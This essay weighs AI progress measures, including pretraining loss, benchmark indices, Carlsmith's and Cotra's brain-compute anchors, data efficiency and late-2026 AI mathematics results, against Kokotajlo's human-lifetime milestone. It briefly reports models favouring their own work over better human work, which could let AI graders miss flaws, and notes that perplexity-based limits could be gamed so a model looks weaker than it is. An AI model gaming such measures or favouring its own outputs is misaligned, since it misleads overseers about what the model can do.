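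Pretraining loss is useful for detecting progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, though, so the figures may not reflect how well the models predict other kinds of text.

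### What prediction misses

Prediction loss describes only the first stage of training, pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss would work less well as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

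Good evidence supports the first of these points. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives them scores of 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released these models almost three years apart, but their losses differ little, so most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training.

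Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of AI progress perplexity misses. He compared the capability scores of models whose weights anyone can download, holding perplexity fixed. The scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. He isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a developer who looked only at perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

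A developer can also easily change a model's perplexity without changing what the model can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Perplexity also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. If a model gives two tokens in a row a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2. If the developer joins them into a single token, the same prediction has a probability of 1/4 and a perplexity of 4.

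Gaming the measure is a serious problem when it is used to set a limit, since a company might want its model to look weaker than it is. It is much less of a problem when engineers use the measure to improve their own designs, because they would only be fooling themselves. They can also divide text the same way in every experiment.

Reinforcement learning needs other signals. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid, but not so easily whether a research plan is good. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that reinforcement learning has suffered from poor measurement. Researchers still rely on variants of PPO, an algorithm about ten years old, and Vinitsky thinks better ones exist. But researchers have no agreed way to turn benchmark results into a ranking of algorithms, so knowledge doesn't build up.

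That is the best evidence that unclear measures slow AI research. But AI has improved quickly despite them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The acceleration came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, the area in which Vinitsky finds evaluation poor. Better tests might have made progress faster still. However, the index consists of benchmarks, and most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on other tasks could be much slower without affecting the score.

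### What one score hides

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into its index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the statistical method, which comes from school and aptitude testing. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test, but the formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model.

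Armer's view that intelligence has many dimensions suggests that success at it can't be measured as simply as success at flight. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

The gap is larger in ordinary work. Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent in the October 2026 round. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra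 and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the real tasks.

The models often reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and failed to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference is especially a problem for developers who use models to grade other models, because the graders could miss the flaws that need fixing.

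Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' ability to do useful work. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and some developers train their models for the tests.

A work trial at a single research group is not a general measure either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. Both studies' results may be right for the tasks they used. If so, asking which model is better at work in general is a bit like asking whether an airliner flies better than a helicopter.

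A high average score can also make a model seem almost ready to work alone when it would be unreliable in a long task. If a job has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

This gives the pessimist a reasonable argument about the brain. Engineers could leave out something that helps people stay consistent or judge their own work, and notice little change in prediction loss or in an average score. But when researchers at Epoch AI gave models ordinary jobs, they found gaps that their index had hidden. They learned of these failures more slowly than a pilot learns of one in a crash, but nothing suggests that finding such gaps takes decades. Fixing them may take much longer, and nobody can tell from a test score how long.

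### Who decides when AI has arrived

The criterion for success at intelligence is as open to dispute as it was in aviation. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about uses of AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that the model is excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at other, closely related ones. Someone who requires a machine to match people at everything can say that the same model isn't AGI yet. More test results may not settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree on every score and still disagree about which abilities should count.

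Kokotajlo's forecast avoids part of this problem because he defines transformative AI by its effect on the world. Economists can measure output and employment without deciding whether a machine is intelligent, just as an airline could count passengers without taking a side in the dispute over Langley. But these effects can only be measured late, and people can still disagree about whether AI caused a change or how large the change must be to count as transformative.

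A disputed threshold causes more trouble when people want to base rules on it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on such limits and put safeguards in place before each step beyond them. A company can't follow a limit until someone decides which score counts, though engineers can keep improving a model while they argue about its overall score.

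## What happened as AI training reached the computation of a human lifetime

Kokotajlo's character Shorty expected human-level AI within a few years of the human-lifetime milestone, the point when a brain-sized network has been trained for a human lifetime. Enough years have passed to start checking this prediction. But Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague in the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, so dating the milestone requires someone else's estimate of how much computation a brain does.

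### From one second to a lifetime

The usual estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods:

- add up what the brain's cells do, in enough detail to reproduce its abilities
- take a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do already, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain
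- work out how much computation physics allows on the brain's energy supply
- look at how much information the brain's parts can send one another

Carlsmith relied mainly on adding up what the cells do. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a one-line version:

10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second

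Carlsmith considered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations a second plausible, and thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not enough to match the brain. He gave a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>, partly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

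A brain performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Counting only the first 18 years would cut the total by less than half, which matters little when the brain's speed is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP in a billion seconds | First known training run above that |
|---|---|---|
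| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2017 at the latest |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | Between September 2021 and April 2022 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | February 2025 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | None |

The dates come from Epoch AI's records. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero passed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2017. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2020, about a third of the central estimate of 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> in September 2021, but that may be too high, because FLAN was a version of Google's LaMDA network, which Epoch AI lists at only 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan reached almost exactly 10<sup>24</sup> that December, and Google's PaLM clearly exceeded it in April 2022 with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Early 2022 is therefore a reasonable date for when training reached the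 central estimate.

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or about 500 times the computation of a human lifetime by Carlsmith's central estimate. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in mid-2026.

People could have paid for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the computation of a human lifetime, before anyone did. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so that much computation cost about ten million dollars. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, running at its full 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, would have finished it in about a month.

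Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold error in the milestone moves its date by only 1.4 years, which limits how much delay the complexity of neurons can cause. Imitating all 86 billion neurons with the 8,000-parameter model of Spieler and colleagues, updated every millisecond at two FLOP per parameter, would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Over a lifetime, that comes to about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure, but training runs would reach it only about four years later. With the much larger network from the 2021 study of a single neuron, the total would be about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which they would reach nine years after Carlsmith's figure. Both delays would be longer if shortages of money or electricity slowed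 growth.

### A network as large as a brain

The milestone also requires a brain-sized network, and no published model is close to that size. PaLM has 540 billion weights, while the brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, roughly two hundred to two thousand times as many. Networks that use only a few of their weights for each token can be larger. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion weights in January 2021, still less than a fiftieth of the lower synapse estimate. Leading companies now rarely publish the size of their models, so a larger one may exist.

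Developers could have done the arithmetic for a brain-sized network. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, which for Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens gives 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, close to Epoch AI's 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Suppose that a network with 10<sup>15</sup> weights read one token a second for a billion seconds:

6 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

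GPT-4 used more than three times that in 2023. Memory would have been a bigger problem. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill 25,000 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs several times more memory.

The result would probably have been poor anyway. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law predicts a loss of

1.69 + 0.003 + 1.24 ≈ 2.9

compared with 1.93 for Chinchilla, which used a tenth of the computation. Nearly all the avoidable error comes from the shortage of text. The formula may not hold for a network so much larger than any they tested, but it explains why nobody was in a hurry to build one. Developers got better results by training smaller networks on far more text than a person could read.

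On the central estimate, AI training passed the computation of a human lifetime in early 2022, but no model whose size is public has met the full milestone, which also requires a brain-sized network. Shorty could say that the forecast's few years have not started yet. That would protect the forecast but make it much less useful, because AI has advanced a long way without such a network.

More computation has not always produced a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods. If they are right, the quality of the leading models still depended on design insight even when all of them had plenty of computation.

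### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, also used the lifetime figure in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, but gave it little weight. The forecast relied on several biological anchors, which are quantities measured or estimated in nature that might show how much computation a machine needs.

The main calculation began with Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's, and assumed ten FLOP per second for each weight, which gives a network of 10<sup>15</sup> weights. She then used scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it. The estimate depends on what she called the horizon, which is roughly how long a learner must wait to find out whether it did well. The wait is a second for a gambler at a slot machine and may be ten years for someone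 starting a company.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP, with 2020 methods) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has information | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
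| All of evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The figure for evolution multiplies 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals and by 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP per second per animal, assuming that practically all animals are tiny worms.

Alexander explains that a lifetime of computation may be too little to train human-level AI because a network starts without a baby's inborn brain structure. This is a version of the brain-complexity argument that can be used to forecast a date. He adds that if 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP were enough, OpenAI should have created human-level AI by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4. GPT-4 used about twenty times that amount and was not human-level AI.

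Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of how fast training methods would improve, the price of computing would fall and companies' spending would grow. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and nearly 80 per cent by 2100.

### Why a brain's budget may not transfer

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

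He argues that the arrival date depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

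Alexander illustrates the danger with a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big. The largest ships were doubling in length about every 18 years. Using a deliberately rough figure for the Moon's size, the scientist's forecast for space travel is 2052, the same year as Cotra's median.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had a good answer to the comparison with watts. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI kept improving as it used more power and had insect-like abilities at about an insect's wattage. AI had followed roughly that pattern with computation. This is a reason to think that computation matters, as Yudkowsky agreed, but a weaker reason to think that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain uses.

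The objection applies to Kokotajlo's milestone as much as to Cotra's anchors, since both are based on humans. If studying the brain shows almost nothing about which parts a machine needs, it would be odd for it to show how much computation the machine needs.

The comparison with flight doesn't remove the difficulty. Power does the same job in a bird and an aeroplane, pushing air, and physics relates that power to the weight it keeps aloft. Even so, the Wright Flyer flew with less power for its weight than a bird has. A FLOP in a language model and a signal at a synapse have no shared job of this kind. In the example of a brain-sized network trained on a billion tokens, the brain's proportions of size and experience gave a worse result than Chinchilla's, with ten times the computation.

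Kokotajlo could reply that the milestone only has to be roughly right. Carl Shulman, in a comment that Alexander quotes, argued that researchers tend to find better methods once they have enough computing power to experiment. If so, engineers might succeed within a few factors of ten of the brain's computation, a gap that would take only a few years to cover at recent growth rates. This is a reasonable defence of the milestone as a rough guide, though it depends more on rapid growth than on anything about the brain.

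### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Alexander returned to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He thought its central forecast of the 2050s was no longer plausible, although most of its assumptions had held up better than those of its critics.

The main mistake was underestimating the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training methods use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computation grew about 3.6-fold a year, and methods became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecasters had expected them to improve by only about 30 per cent. Alexander took his figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data.

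Over five years, annual growth of 3.6-fold multiplies effective computation by about 600, and annual growth of 10.7-fold multiplies it by about 140,000. Cotra's middle anchor of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP is about three billion times the computation used to train GPT-3. Growing that much would take 17 years at the lower rate and nine at the higher rate, which would reach the anchor in about 2029. Cotra's median was later than this because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers.

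Cotra had based her estimate of how quickly methods would improve mainly on one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation a network needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra guessed that progress on transformative AI would be slower because researchers could not work on it directly, so she chose a halving time of two to three years. She admitted that she had spent less time on this number than on any other important one. Alexander points out that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where researchers still had many improvements to find.

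The correction helps both sides of the dispute over biological anchors. Yudkowsky expected forecasts like Cotra's to come out too late because people keep learning how to do more with less computation, and that is roughly what happened. But he also expected these gains to come from new approaches that nobody could fit into a trend. Alexander thinks nothing that disruptive has happened, even counting reasoning models, which changed the trend in 2024.

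On a logarithmic scale, better methods supplied nearly half the growth in effective computation. This partly counts against Shorty's argument, because these methods were the "details" that Shorty expected engineers to work out, and they turned out to be about as important as the hardware. But Shorty was right that engineers would keep finding them quickly.

### Learning from less

Data efficiency is the strongest candidate for a property of the brain that machines need and engineers can't easily supply. Kokotajlo gave a bad and a good version of the argument based on data efficiency.

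The bad version of the argument is that transformative AI is not near because people learn from much less data than AI systems do, and data efficiency is so important that a person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled. Kokotajlo replied that a bird as wasteful of energy as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, yet aeroplanes work.

The good version, which Kokotajlo adapted from Cotra, tries to show both that machines need the property and that they won't get it soon:

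1. Some jobs, such as driving trucks, produce plenty of data, but automating them would not transform the world.
2. The jobs that would, such as running companies, leading armies and designing chips, supply experience slowly.
3. A slow learner would make expensive mistakes in these jobs, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had them.
4. Researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people.
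5. Bigger networks do learn more from the same data, but the trend leaves them well behind people even after several more factors of ten.
6. Searching for a better design as evolution did would take far too much computation.
7. So transformative AI is probably decades away.

Kokotajlo added that efficient learning probably doesn't require a brain-sized network. If researchers had failed for several decades to make small networks learn efficiently, another decade with big ones might not help. He still did not accept the argument, partly because he had not checked its claims and some of them looked false to him.

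Large language models are trained on far more words than people hear. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that is nearly 16 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. The model was therefore trained on between 140,000 and 500,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard.

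Children also see and touch things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, which is comparable to the amount of text a large language model is trained on. But blind children learn to talk too, so sight can't be the main explanation for why children need to hear so little speech to learn a language.

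Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law supports the claim about bigger networks. Under this law, Chinchilla would need about 320 billion tokens to reach the same loss even if it had infinitely many weights. That is less than a quarter of what it actually used, but hundreds of times what a person reads or hears by adulthood, so size alone does not close the gap.

Better training methods can close some of the data gap. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a language model could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. Repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made results worse, because the network began to memorise. They got around this by penalising large weights about thirty times as strongly as usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. By their estimate, the best combination would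 match a standard method that used 5.17 times as much data. Computation clearly replaced some data here, but a fivefold saving is small compared with a gap of more than a hundred thousandfold.

Small networks have also done surprisingly well on narrow tasks. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) trained a network of only seven million weights on about a thousand coloured-grid puzzles and many altered copies of them. The network solved 45 per cent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. It could not do anything else, so it provides little evidence about how to learn a profession from a few years' experience.

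However, the amount of training text may be the wrong thing to compare. A company that gives a trained model a new job usually supplies instructions, documents and a few examples rather than training it again from random weights. Training then plays part of the role that evolution played for people, and Kokotajlo's good argument depends on how fast the finished model learns on the job. In 2026, the best models did well on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which give only a few examples each, but did badly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and fell short on Epoch AI's own work.

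### Mathematics in late 2026

People once thought mathematical research needed a very good brain. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

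On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. The hypothesis, open for 167 years, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checkers.

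Nobody has a version of the proof that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Like an early aeroplane, the proof works, but it has little of the economy that a mathematician would admire.

Mathematics suits a learner that needs a lot of practice, because a proof checker can grade any number of attempts without waiting for events in the world, and a wrong proof wastes only computer time. These results refute the idea that to do any original research, a machine must learn from as little data as a person does. Kokotajlo's argument about running a company is still good, because a serious mistake there can waste a year that nobody can replay.

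### Complexity and dates

The networks behind these results have none of the brain's dendrites, chemical signals or thousands of cell types, which is strong evidence that a machine can do advanced mathematics without them. A defender of the brain-complexity argument can still say that the networks learned from text that people wrote, or that other kinds of work need something they lack. But anyone who predicted in 2020 that AI would not do research mathematics until engineers understood the neuron would have been wrong.

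The results are a less certain guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's next update shortened the timelines slightly again.

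The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November sharply shortened its timelines. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is much more direct evidence than any comparison with a brain. These forecasts come from people who have expected short timelines for years, and they could be wrong.

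If human-level AI arrives between 2027 and 2030, it will have come five to eight years after AI training reached the computation of a human lifetime in early 2022. Powered flight came nine years after Maxim's engine matched bird muscle. Both intervals are longer than "a few years" but much shorter than Longs's view suggests.

How much the wait so far counts against Shorty depends on which milestone one uses. As an illustration, suppose Shorty's view gave human-level AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving within five years of the milestone, and Longs's view gave it 10 per cent. If the milestone was 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and human-level AI is not here yet, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should lower Shorty's chances to

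0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31 per cent

If the milestone was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it was reached less than two years ago. Assuming the chance of success in that period was 20 per cent if Shorty's view is right and 3 per cent if it is wrong, the probability that it is right falls only to 45 per cent.

The progress in mathematics, by contrast, favours Shorty's view. If results like those of late 2026 were three times as likely on Shorty's view as on Longs's, they would raise the 31 per cent to 57 per cent and the 45 per cent to 71 per cent. Most of that support would come from what AI systems can now do, with very little from the number of synapses in a brain.
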